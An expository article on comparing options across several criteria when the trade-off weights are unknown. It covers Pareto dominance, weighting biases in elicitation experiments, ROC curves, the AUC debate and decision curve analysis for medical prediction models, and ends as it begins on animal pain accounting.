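# Comparing options on several criteria when the weights are left open

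## Options, criteria and weights, and why weights are left open

Multi-criteria decision analysis is the study of choices that involve several conflicting criteria. For example, a car buyer wants comfort and a low price, and a central bank wants low inflation and low unemployment. Engineers and computer scientists study the same problem under the name multi-objective optimisation. Often one can measure how well every option does on each criterion but has no agreed figure for how much gain on one makes up for a loss on another, though one can still conclude a good deal without that figure.

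A *criterion* is something options are scored on, such as cost or safety. Higher scores are better here, so a cheap flat scores high on cost. An option's *profile* is its list of scores, one for each criterion. For example, four flats scored from 0 to 10 on cost and then on quiet might have these profiles: A (9, 1), B (4, 4), C (1, 9) and D (3, 3). A is cheap and noisy, C is quiet and expensive, and B and D are middling on both.

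One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. B dominates D because it is both cheaper and quieter, so we can discard D without knowing the tenant's tastes. None of the other options dominates another. The *Pareto front*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of options that no available option dominates. Here it consists of A, B and C.

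Even ruling out D depends on two conditions. First, the criteria must include everything that matters to the tenant. If D has a garden and the tenant likes gardens, the case against D no longer holds. Second, the dominating option, B, must be available. If someone else rents B first, D returns to the front.

The tenant can choose among A, B and C by weighting the criteria. *Weights* are non-negative numbers that set how much one unit of each criterion counts. The *weighted sum* of an option is found by multiplying each of its scores by the criterion's weight and adding the results. The ratio of two weights is an *exchange rate*, the amount of one criterion that makes up for losing one unit of another. With two criteria, a single number w between 0 and 1 is enough, because cheapness can get weight w and quiet 1 − w. A's weighted sum is then 9w + (1 − w) = 1 + 8w, and C's is 9 − 8w. B's is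 4 and D's is 3 whatever w is.

| Weight on cheapness (w) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (9, 1) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| B (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C (1, 9) | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| D (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

C has the highest weighted sum when w is below one half, and A has the highest when w is above it. B beats A only when w is below 3/8 and beats C only when w is above 5/8, so it is never best, even though it is undominated. An option is *supported* if it has the highest weighted sum under at least one weighting, as A and C do. An undominated option that never does, such as B, is *unsupported*. A and C also form a coverage set, which is a set that contains a best option for every weighting a user might have.

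Whether B's failure is a problem depends on whether people's preferences take the form of a weighted sum. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, separates compensatory methods, in which a good score on one criterion can offset a poor score on another, from non-compensatory ones, which use thresholds and vetoes. A tenant who refuses any flat that scores below 2 on either criterion has only B and D left, and will take B. No value of w reproduces this choice, even though there is nothing odd about it.

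### Three facts about weights and fronts

The example illustrates three general facts, each with a short proof.

Dominance can be expressed in terms of weights. *One profile is at least as good as another on every criterion exactly when its weighted sum is at least as high under all non-negative weights.* If x is at least as good as y on every criterion, the inequalities still hold after multiplying by non-negative weights and adding. Conversely, suppose x's weighted sum is at least as high as y's under all non-negative weights. Putting all the weight on the first criterion shows that x is at least as good as y on that criterion, and the same argument applies to every other criterion.

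Someone who rules out no weightings, and accepts a conclusion only when it holds under all of them, can conclude only what comparing the options criterion by criterion already shows. A stronger conclusion requires either a smaller *weight set* (the weightings that nobody has ruled out) or another kind of assumption.

The second fact gives an easy way to find points on the front. *An option that maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights is on the front.* If another option dominated it, that option would do at least as well in every term of the sum and strictly better in one, so its total would be higher and the first option would not be a maximiser. The weights must be strictly positive. If we add a flat E with profile (9, 0) and set w to 1, quiet no longer counts, so E ties with A for first place even though A dominates E.

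The third fact is the converse, which holds under a condition. *If the attainable profiles form a convex set, every option on the front maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights that are not all zero.* A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. To prove the result, take a profile x on the front and consider the set of all conceivable profiles that are better than x on every criterion. None of them is attainable, or x would not be on the front. This set and the attainable set are both convex and have no point in common, so a standard theorem of geometry guarantees a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) with one set on each side. The direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the better profiles, gives the weights. None of the weights can be negative, because the better profiles extend upwards without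 limit on every criterion, and a negative weight would put some of them on the wrong side of the boundary. The profile x lies on the boundary, because it is attainable and some better profiles are as close to it as one likes. No attainable profile lies beyond the boundary, so x has the highest weighted sum.

Some weights may have to be zero to select certain points on the front. If the attainable profiles fill a disc, its rightmost point is on the front but ranks highest only when the vertical criterion has zero weight.

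Weighting misses B because the four options are separate points, which do not form a convex set. The line from A to C passes through (5, 5), which would dominate B if it were attainable. A coin toss between A and C yields (5, 5) on average, so a chooser who accepts such averages can fill the gap by randomising. Otherwise, trying all the weights finds the entire front when the attainable set is convex, but can miss large parts of it when there are only a few separate options.

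### Units

Suppose that an agent rescores cheapness out of 100. The profiles become A (90, 1), B (40, 4), C (10, 9) and D (30, 3). B still dominates D and no other dominance relation changes, because dominance depends only on which option scores higher on each criterion. At w = 0.5, flats A and C tied at 5 on the old scale, but on the new scale A scores 45.5 and C scores 9.5. A tenant who thinks she is weighing the two criteria evenly now strongly favours low rent. To restore the tie, the weight on cheapness must be a tenth of the weight on quiet.

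A weight has no meaning apart from the unit it multiplies. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns practitioners that the final ranking of options depends on the scales chosen for scoring them, even when the weights are held constant.

Multiplying a criterion by ten doesn't change the list of supported options, since adjusting its weight can always undo the multiplication. A nonlinear change of scale can change the list. Suppose every score is replaced by its logarithm, as one might do if each doubling seemed equally valuable. At equal weights, B now scores 1.39 and A and C score 1.10 each, so B is the best option, although no weighting could make it best before. Neither change affects which options are dominated. "Undominated" is thus a much more robust label than "supported", which depends on how somebody decided to turn rents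 and decibels into scores.

### When preferences enter

Methods differ in when they use someone's preferences. The tenant can state weights *before* the search, and an analyst or a computer then finds the best flat for those weights. This takes little work, but it commits her before she knows what is available. She can instead choose *after* the search, when the analyst has worked out the front and shows her A, B and C. That works well with three flats but badly with three hundred, and fronts grow quickly as criteria are added. If scores were random and independent, the chance that a given option dominates another would be one in four with two criteria and about one in a thousand with ten. Other methods gather preferences *during* the search. The analyst shows the tenant a couple of options, asks what she would like to change, and searches further in that direction.

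The tenant may also never state any weights, in which case the analyst looks for a neutral compromise. One common method takes the best score on each criterion, here (9, 9), and picks the option closest to it. By straight-line distance, that is B, at about 7.1 against 8 for both A and C. If the analyst adds up the two shortfalls instead, A and C tie for closest at 8 each, and B is at 10. The analyst's choice of distance therefore decides which options come out ahead, in place of a preference from the tenant.

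Partial information about the weights can be enough to settle a choice. If the tenant says only that a point of cheapness counts for at least as much as a point of quiet, the weight set shrinks to values of w from 0.5 to 1, and no option beats A anywhere in that range. When a ranking of the criteria does not settle the choice, some analysts convert it into numerical weights. Danielson surveys almost five decades of formulas for doing so. The best known of the older ones, the rank order centroid, averages all weightings that agree with the ranking, which gives 0.75 and 0.25 for two criteria. In simulations it picked the truly best option more often than equal weights did. Using it still means guessing the tenant's weights, which is unnecessary here because no option beats A at any weight in the set.

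### Reasons for withholding weights

The simplest reason to leave the weights open is that the user is not yet known. A manufacturer settles a car's design years before anyone buys it. The buyer will have a preference about how much fuel economy to give up for comfort, but the designer cannot ask the buyer, so it is sensible to prepare a good range of designs to choose from.

In other cases the users are known but disagree about the weights. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, describes a set of traffic plans for the Helsinki region, with criteria ranging from travelling time and comfort to pollution, urban scenery and investment cost. Commuters, residents and the treasury could each weight these criteria differently, and further study of traffic would not make them agree. Their weights can be averaged, but that requires deciding how much each party counts. The four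 flats show how much this decision can matter. Suppose two people must share a flat, one with w = 0.9 and the other with w = 0.1. A is worth 8.2 to the first and 1.8 to the second, C is worth 1.8 to the first and 8.2 to the second, and B is worth 4 to both. B is not the best option under any weights, but it may be the one both people can accept.

In a third kind of case, the exchange rate is a fact that nobody has established. Suppose two pollutants matter only because of the illness they cause. Epidemiologists should then work out how many tonnes of one are as bad as a tonne of the other, and it would be a mistake to rely on people's tastes. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, discuss this problem in terms of proxy attributes, indirect measures that stand in for what people care about. They cite an experiment on pollution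 control in which participants gave too much weight to emissions compared with illness. In such cases, unlike in the quarrel over traffic, research can shrink the weight set.

Law or ethics may also forbid anyone to state the rate. A legislature can bar an agency from putting a price on a year of life, or from giving one group's interests less weight than another's. The agency's decisions may well still imply a rate, which an outsider could try to infer, but the agency is not allowed to write it down and calculate with it.

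A person may also have no exact rate at which she would trade one criterion for another. Someone torn between two very different careers may stay just as torn when one of them offers a slightly higher salary. If she had valued the two equally, we would expect the extra salary to decide it. If she has no exact rate, she leaves the weights open because she has none to give. That is a problem for every method that treats the weight set as a range containing the true weighting.

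These reasons can overlap, and people are not always clear about which one they have. The reason matters because a survey of users, a negotiation and a laboratory study address different problems.

### How stated weights move with the question

Even if there is only one tenant, the analyst knows who she is, and she is willing to answer, her answer will still depend on how the analyst phrases the question.

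Part of the problem is that people rate the "importance" of a criterion without thinking about units. Pöyhönen gives the example of a job seeker who says salary matters most but would not take an otherwise worse job for ten marks more. In the theory behind most weighting methods, a weight refers to the change from the worst level of a criterion to the best. If the gap between the cheapest and most expensive options widens from €100,000 to €500,000, the weight on cost should rise. Fischer (1995) tested this in two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. When people rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the range. Two methods that make people think about specific changes in the outcomes produced weights that did change, but less than they should have.

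The weights people give also depend on the number they start from. In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) had each participant in an Internet experiment weight the same criteria by five methods, and the methods gave different weights. Pöyhönen attributes this to people stepping up or down from whatever number the method supplies. A person told to give 10 points to the least important of four criteria might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. The same person, told to give 100 to the most important, might answer 70, 80, 90 and 100. The ranking is identical, but the top criterion gets half of the total weight in the first case and 29 per cent in the second.

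The most studied distortion is the *splitting bias*, in which the parts of a divided criterion tend to receive more weight together than the whole did. In an extreme case, someone who spreads weight evenly over "cost" and "environment" gives the environment one half. If an analyst replaces "environment" with water quality, birds and scenery, the same person gives those three criteria a total of three quarters. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, took two sets of weights from each of a group of electric utility employees. The results were consistent with people starting from an equal division and adjusting it too little.

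In all five experiments on the splitting bias that Marttunen and colleagues found, split and unsplit weights differed. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tried to remove the bias through instruction and training in a real case, the regulation of a lake and river system. Most of the university students avoided the bias, but nearly all of the local residents still showed it, and the total weight they gave a criterion grew in proportion to the number of parts it was split into. This is worrying because the residents' weights are the ones that would count in a real consultation.

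Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that group averages like these can show a bias that a given individual does not have. When Pöyhönen looked at individuals, the biases remained but were less uniform. Splitting a criterion lowered its weight for some people and raised it for others.

Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) avoid part of this difficulty in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* by comparing each person with themselves. For their experiment, they recruited 440 people in six European countries and kept 336 after removing incomplete and unusable answers. The participants considered imaginary flats that differed in monthly rent (€600 to €1,500), length of commute (5 to 15 kilometres) and distance to a shopping centre (100 to 500 metres). They first ranked these three criteria, and 85 per cent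 put rent at the top.

Participants then made trade-offs. For example, a participant who ranks rent first, the commute second and the shops last compares two flats, both with the shops at their farthest. The first has the highest rent, €1,500, and the shortest commute. The second has the longest commute, and she lowers its rent from €1,500 until the two flats seem equally good. If that cut is worth half as much to her as the full drop to €600, the commute has half the weight of rent. Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number, can make her stop lowering the rent too soon, so that the commute gets too little weight.

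The same weight can also be found by using the least important criterion as the yardstick. She then says how much shorter the commute would have to be to match the whole improvement in the distance to the shops. If she stops too soon, she equates that improvement with only a kilometre or two of commuting, and the commute gets too much weight. A perfectly consistent person would get the same weights both ways.

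The participants' weights depended on which criterion was the yardstick. The average weights on the first, second and third criterion were 0.592, 0.272 and 0.135 when the yardstick was the most important criterion, and 0.553, 0.331 and 0.116 when it was the least important one. All three differences were statistically significant and in the direction expected from anchoring. For one participant, the weight on the second criterion differed by 0.66 between the two yardsticks.

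The averages differ enough to change a decision, though they may look close. Suppose one flat is cheaper by half the range of rents, another has a commute shorter by the whole range, everything else is equal, and value rises evenly along each scale. The cheaper flat wins under the first set of weights, 0.296 to 0.272, but loses under the second, 0.277 to 0.331.

The experiment shows that the two routes give inconsistent weights, but it cannot show which route is better because there are no true weights to compare them with. Sun and colleagues recommend using both routes and fitting one set of weights to all the answers. The fitted average for the top two criteria fell between the two extremes, as a compromise between two sets of answers almost inevitably would. The participants also had no chance to review and revise their answers, which a good analyst would have insisted on. Sun (2026),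 in *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, adds that weights shift depending on whether a change is framed as a gain or a loss, and on which option is the status quo.

Most of these experiments used hypothetical choices, and many used students, so Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions. The laboratory results applied in part to these decisions. They found signs that the way analysts had grouped the criteria affected the weights, but no evidence of a general tendency towards equal weights.

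People can still have preferences, but this suggests reading a stated weight as the middle of a range. Some methods let people give intervals from the start. How much the imprecision matters depends on the options. A tenant who gives cheapness a weight of 0.7, but might as easily have said 0.6, should take flat A either way. If a tenant says 0.52 but might have said 0.48, the wording of the question could determine whether they choose the cheapest flat on the list or the most expensive.

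## Comparing diagnostic tests when the cost of each error is unknown

Many diagnostic tests give a number, such as the level of a protein in the blood or a probability that a computer model calculates from several measurements. A doctor acts when the number passes a threshold. The test may flag a healthy person (a *false alarm*), who may then have a needless biopsy, or fail to flag a sick one (a *miss*). Lowering the threshold gives fewer misses and more false alarms. How many false alarms are as bad as one miss depends on the treatment and the patient, so people often have to compare tests without knowing this ratio.

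The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots a test's detection rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. The detection rate, on the vertical axis, is the share of sick people whom the test flags. The false-alarm rate, on the horizontal axis, is the share of healthy people whom it flags. A threshold so high that the test flags nobody gives the bottom left corner, (0, 0), and one so low that it flags everybody gives the top right corner, (1, 1). A perfect test reaches the top left corner, and flagging people at random gives the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

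If one test's curve lies above another's everywhere between the two corners, it is the better test whatever the costs of the two errors and the disease rate. For any threshold on the lower test, some threshold on the higher one gives the same false-alarm rate and a higher detection rate. The tests tie only when the costs are so lopsided that the clinic should flag everybody or nobody without testing.

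Such clear wins are rare. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, cites a comparison of several classifiers (rules that sort cases into two classes) on ten datasets. A single classifier was best throughout on only one of them. Hand adds that developers usually compare a test with a slightly altered version of itself, and that similar curves are likely to cross.

### Weights as slopes

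When curves cross, the choice depends on costs. Let s be the share of people who are sick, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. A test with false-alarm rate f and detection rate d then has an average cost per person of

s(1 − d)M + (1 − s)fA.

Moving from one point to another leaves this cost unchanged if the saving on misses, sM times the rise in d, equals the extra spending on false alarms, (1 − s)A times the rise in f. Points of equal cost therefore lie on a straight line with slope

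(1 − s)A / (sM),

or (share healthy × cost of a false alarm) / (share sick × cost of a miss). Lines nearer the top left corner have lower costs. To find the best test, one slides a line with this slope towards that corner until it is about to leave the last available point.

The slope is the number of percentage points of detection that make up for one more percentage point of false alarms. It depends on the disease rate because one per cent of the healthy is a larger group when the disease is rare. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give an example in which negative cases outnumber positive ones by five to one. The slope is then 5 if the two errors cost the same, and 1/5 if a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm.

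A clinic can choose among three yes-or-no tests, listed with the false-alarm rate first and the detection rate second: X (0.10, 0.60), Y (0.30, 0.85) and Z (0.20, 0.65). It can also flag nobody (0, 0) or everybody (1, 1). The line from (0, 0) to X has slope 6, the line from X to Y has slope 1.25, and the line from Y to (1, 1) has slope 0.15/0.70, or about 0.21. The best choice changes at these three slopes.

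| Slope | Best choice | Cost of a miss, in false alarms, if 10% are sick | The same if 1% are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 6 | Flag nobody | Below 1.5 | Below 16.5 |
| 1.25 to 6 | X | 1.5 to 7.2 | 16.5 to 79.2 |
| 0.21 to 1.25 | Y | 7.2 to 42 | 79.2 to 462 |
| Below 0.21 | Flag everybody | Above 42 | Above 462 |

Two clinics that both consider a miss as bad as 20 false alarms should therefore use different tests if one treats referred patients, 10 per cent of whom are sick, and the other screens a population in which 1 per cent are sick.

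Z appears nowhere in the table, although neither X nor Y dominates it. A clinic that tossed a coin for each patient to choose between X and Y would have the same false-alarm rate as Z, 0.20, but would catch 72.5 per cent of the sick, against Z's 65 per cent. Hand describes this kind of random mixing as a real way to improve a classifier. A clinic that objects to treating identical patients differently can still do better than Z by using only X or only Y, whichever has the lower total cost. The mixture's cost is the average of X's and Y's, so the lower of the two is no higher than the mixture's, which is lower than Z's. If 10 per cent of 1,000 people are sick and a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the total cost, counted in false alarms, is 405 for Y, 450 for X and 495 for Z.

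The upper boundary that runs from (0, 0) through X and Y to (1, 1) is called the *convex hull*. Its corners are the supported options from the previous section. Provost and Fawcett show that a classifier is optimal under some combination of costs and class sizes only if it lies on this boundary, so a developer can discard all the others. A new classifier is useful only if it extends the hull. The method can eliminate a test even if no single rival beats its curve everywhere, as long as the hull formed by several rivals lies above that curve.

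Discarding Z assumes that the total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual errors. A hospital that can cope with false alarms in at most 20 per cent of healthy people, and refuses to randomise, would choose Z, an unsupported option, as did the tenant who set a minimum score for each criterion.

### Summaries with a slope built in

Many researchers report a single number to avoid setting the cost of each error, but the usual numbers already assume those costs. Accuracy, the share of people whom a test classifies correctly, counts both errors equally. At a disease rate of 10 per cent, this equal weighting gives a slope of 9. By this measure the best policy is to flag nobody, which is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for X and 71.5 per cent for Y.

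The Youden index is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. It treats a one-point gain in detection as worth a one-point rise in false alarms (a slope of 1), however common the disease is. It therefore gives a miss more weight relative to a false alarm the rarer the disease is, whatever the disease. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reject the index for setting thresholds because it treats catching the sick and sparing the healthy as equally important, which is almost never right in medicine.

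The most popular summary is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It runs from 0.5 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Anyone who analyses the same data gets the same figure, and nobody has to state the cost of each error.

For a yes-or-no test, the curve is two straight lines that meet at the test's point. The areas under the curves are 0.75 for X, 0.775 for Y and 0.725 for Z. The curves of X and Y cross at a false-alarm rate of about 0.23. Y has the larger area, but X is the better choice whenever the slope is above 1.25. Economists face the same difficulty when they compare income distributions whose Lorenz curves cross.

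### Hand's objection to the area

Researchers had long known that the area under the ROC curve can mislead when two tests' curves cross. Hand argued that it has a deeper fault: the relative weight it gives to false positives and false negatives differs from test to test.

His argument begins with a clinic that knows the cost of a false alarm, A, and the cost of a miss, M. If a person's risk of disease is p, treating them has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and not treating them has an expected cost of pM. These are equal when p is A/(A + M), the break-even risk, t. The clinic should treat people whose risk is above t. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, t is 10 per cent.

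If the costs are unknown, a researcher could work out the lowest cost the test allows at each value of t, weight each value by how plausible it is, and take the average. Hand proved that with one particular set of weights, and with costs scaled so that A + M = 1, this average is 2s(1 − s)(1 − AUC), so a larger AUC always means a lower average cost. However, the weight on each value of t has to be the share of people who have exactly that risk of disease given their test result, so the weights depend on the test.

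The weights for X and Y are easy to find. With 10 per cent of people sick, they are as follows.

| Test result | Share of people with this result (the weight) | Share of them who are sick (t) | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| X positive | 15% | 40% | 1.5 |
| X negative | 85% | 4.7% | 20 |
| Y positive | 35.5% | 24% | 3.2 |
| Y negative | 64.5% | 2.3% | 42 |

X's area therefore reflects its performance for users who think a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, with some weight on users who think it is as bad as 1.5. Y's area reflects its performance for users who put the figure at 42 or 3.2. The average costs, 0.045 for X and 0.0405 for Y, match the formula, but they are averages over different users. Hand likens this to comparing one person's height in inches with another's in centimetres. How bad a miss is depends on the disease and its treatment, not on which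 test the laboratory uses.

Hand's remedy is the *H measure*, which uses the same weights for every classifier. Ideally, experts on the problem would choose these weights. As a default he proposed the Beta(2, 2) distribution, which peaks where the two errors cost the same and falls to zero at the extremes. He admitted that this choice was arbitrary. It also suits much of medicine poorly, because it gives a break-even risk of 10 per cent little more than a third of the weight it gives one of 50 per cent. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, changed the default to suit problems in which one class is much rarer than the other. The new distribution peaks where the costs of the two errors are in inverse proportion to the sizes of the classes.

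Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the fault lies in Hand's assumption that every user sets the best possible threshold for their costs. They called this too optimistic, because users may know nothing about ROC curves, and the best threshold on old data may not be the best on new patients.

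They instead choose a person at random from the data and use that person's score as the threshold. The slope, which combines costs and disease rate, varies independently of the threshold and is spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected loss is then (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4. A larger area again means a lower loss, but now the weights on costs are the same for every test. Even a perfect test has an expected loss of a quarter, because many of the random thresholds are poorly placed.

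This makes the area consistent, but it unrealistically assumes that the threshold is drawn independently of the costs, so a doctor who most fears missing a cancer is as likely to set a high threshold as one who most fears needless surgery. Hand's criticism still applies to the area as a measure of how a test performs when people set thresholds to suit their costs, but not as a measure of how well the test ranks the sick above the healthy. Flach and colleagues point out that nobody disputes the second reading.

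They also show that H is closely related to an older measure, the area under the cost curve. The cost curve plots the lowest achievable loss against the slope, and the area under it gives equal weight to all parts of the scale. They see no better reason for Hand's bell-like curve than for equal weights, yet these measures can rank the same classifiers in different orders. Any single number for the whole curve needs some set of weights, and neither side derives its weights from a medical problem.

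### Decision curves

Vickers and Elkin proposed in 2006 to stop averaging and show the result for each break-even risk separately. Their method, *decision curve analysis*, has become the standard way to judge whether a medical prediction model would be useful. It calls the break-even risk the *threshold probability*. In a group of n people, a test's *net benefit* at threshold t is

(true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t).

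A true positive is a sick person whom the test flags, and a false positive, or false alarm, is a healthy person whom it flags. The factor t/(1 − t) equals A/M, the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. At a threshold of 10 per cent it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one detected case. A decision curve plots net benefit against t for each test, for treating everybody and for treating nobody, which always has a net benefit of zero.

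With 10 per cent of people sick, the curves for the three tests pass through these values, given here per 1,000 people.

| Threshold | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 90.9 | 52.6 | 0 | −125 | −800 |
| X | 59.1 | 55.3 | 50 | 37.5 | −30 |
| Y | 82.3 | 70.8 | 55 | 17.5 | −185 |
| Z | 63.2 | 55.5 | 45 | 20 | −115 |

One reads the table, like the plot, down a column. At a threshold of 10 per cent, Y is best, and its value of 55 means that using Y is as good as finding 55 sick people per 1,000 with no false alarms. Compared with treating everybody, using Y is as good as sparing 495 healthy people per 1,000 from treatment without missing anyone who is sick. Reading across, treating everybody is best up to a threshold of 2.3 per cent, Y from there to 12.2 per cent, X from there to 40 per cent, and treating nobody above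 that. These thresholds are the slopes of the convex hull converted into risks.

Someone must still decide which thresholds are reasonable, but a range is enough. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the example of men who may need a biopsy because they have a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10 per cent. A man with young children might want a lower threshold, and an older man who dislikes invasive procedures might want a higher one. Vickers and colleagues consider any threshold above 20 per cent unreasonable. In their invented data, a prediction model has the highest net benefit at every threshold from about 3 per cent to 20 per cent. Doctors and patients whose thresholds fall within that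 range can therefore use the model without agreeing on a single threshold.

If the curves cross inside the range, as those of X and Y would between 5 and 20 per cent, averaging net benefit over the range brings the hidden weights back. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*. Net benefit counts a detected case as 1 at every threshold, so only the cost of a false alarm varies. Brier loss, an equally valid measure, keeps the sum of the two costs fixed. The two measures always select the same test at any one threshold, but they can disagree when averaged over several. Averaged over thresholds of 4 and 20 per cent, X has the higher net benefit, 46.9 per 1,000 against 45.6 for Y, but Y has the lower Brier loss, 0.0912 against 0.0920.

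The right average depends on why the thresholds differ. In prostate screening, younger men have lower thresholds partly because they can lose more years of life to a missed cancer, so counting every detected cancer as 1 undervalues detecting theirs. Millard and colleagues advise using the clinical situation to work out how bad each error is. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of net benefit for models that inform a range of decisions, and applies it to two cases in heart disease prevention.

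### What current guidance recommends

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures for medical prediction models. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four things as essential to report: the area under the ROC curve, a plot of calibration (how well predicted risks match observed rates), a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the disease.

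The area is thus still worth using, but only as a measure of ranking. Van Calster and colleagues say that no area is high enough to show that a model is useful. One reason is that the area does not measure calibration. If a programming error divided every predicted risk by ten, the ranking and the area would stay the same, but a patient whose true risk was 40 per cent would hear that it was 4 per cent and might refuse a biopsy.

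*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) links calibration to net benefit. At threshold t, a model has a higher net benefit than treating nobody exactly when the proportion of sick people among those it flags is above t. It has a higher net benefit than treating everybody exactly when the proportion of sick people among those it does not flag is below t.

Hoessly advises showing statistical uncertainty on decision curves, but Vickers and colleagues had already argued that someone who must choose now should take the option with the highest expected benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant, just as one would take the bus route that has been faster on average. They accept that confidence intervals can help to decide whether more research is needed. The two positions are compatible if analysts use the intervals to decide whether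 to collect more data, rather than which test to choose.

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate their advice with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In data from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the model's area under the curve was 0.91. Clinicians from several countries had suggested risk thresholds from 5 to 40 per cent. Throughout that range, using the model had a higher net benefit than giving advanced surgery to everyone or to no one.

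At the commonly recommended threshold of 10 per cent, ADNEX flagged 414 women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones, and missed 20 malignant tumours. Its net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving everyone advanced surgery. The gap is small, even though the model is accurate, because almost half of the women had cancer and operating on everyone was already a reasonable policy. The difference in surgery is still substantial, equivalent to about 130 fewer unnecessary advanced operations per 1,000 women with no more missed cancers.

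The model was also poorly calibrated in this group, which had 23 per cent more cancers than predicted. At low thresholds, a model that underestimates risk can be worse than treating everybody. This one still passed by Hoessly's rule, because only 6.3 per cent of the women below the 10 per cent threshold had cancer. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the predicted risks, calibration improved but accuracy at the 10 per cent threshold fell. Accuracy counts a needless operation and a missed cancer equally, whereas that threshold implies that a needless operation is one ninth as bad.

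A model for predicting diabetes in pregnancy did much less well. According to *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques*, it beat both default policies, treating everybody and treating nobody, only at thresholds from about 12.5 to 14.5 per cent. That range includes the disease rate of 14.4 per cent, the threshold at which any model can most easily beat both policies because each has a net benefit of zero. A doctor with a threshold of 10 or 20 per cent would have done at least as well without the model.

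## Choosing how to reduce animal pain without knowing how intensities compare

Charities, regulators and food companies have to choose among reforms that prevent different amounts of mild discomfort and severe pain in animals. A hen can't tell them how many hours of mild discomfort she would accept to avoid an hour of severe pain, the way doctors and patients can say roughly how many needless biopsies they would accept to avoid one missed cancer.

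The Welfare Footprint Institute, which studies the welfare of farmed animals, leaves this exchange rate open. Its *Cumulative Pain Framework* counts the hours that an animal spends in pain at each of four intensities. Pain here means any unpleasant feeling, including hunger, fear and frustration. The Welfare Footprint Institute defines the intensities mainly by how far the feeling disrupts the animal's behaviour:

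- *Annoying* pain is unpleasant, but the animal can ignore it most of the time and still enjoys things such as play.
- *Hurtful* pain is on the animal's mind most of the time. It still eats and forages, though less than usual, and it stops playing.
- *Disabling* pain is continuously distressing, takes priority over most behaviour and rules out any enjoyment.
- *Excruciating* pain is so extreme that an animal would not normally tolerate it even for a few seconds. Scalding is an example.

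To estimate the hours, researchers divide an episode of pain, such as the pain from a healing fracture, into phases. They estimate how long each phase lasts and how likely each intensity is during it. A 10-hour phase that is 60 per cent likely to be Hurtful and 40 per cent likely to be Disabling counts as 6 hours of Hurtful pain and 4 hours of Disabling pain. They then multiply the hours by the share of animals affected. If a condition causes 10 hours of Disabling pain in each affected bird and 70 per cent of a flock has the condition, the average across the flock is 7 hours per bird.

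Adding up the conditions gives four totals. The institute's glossary, *Welfare Footprint Framework*, defines Cumulative Pain as these separate totals, not as a single weighted score.

### Estimates for two reforms

The institute has studied the move from cages to aviaries, which are indoor systems where hens can walk about, perch and nest. According to *Welfare Footprint Project*, a summary of that study, each hen kept in an aviary instead of a conventional cage spends 4,645 fewer hours in Annoying pain, 2,313 fewer in Hurtful pain and 275 fewer in Disabling pain. *Improving hen welfare* reports that each hen also avoids 36 seconds of Excruciating pain. On these estimates, hens in aviaries have less pain at each of the four intensities, so aviaries dominate cages and we can choose between them without weights.

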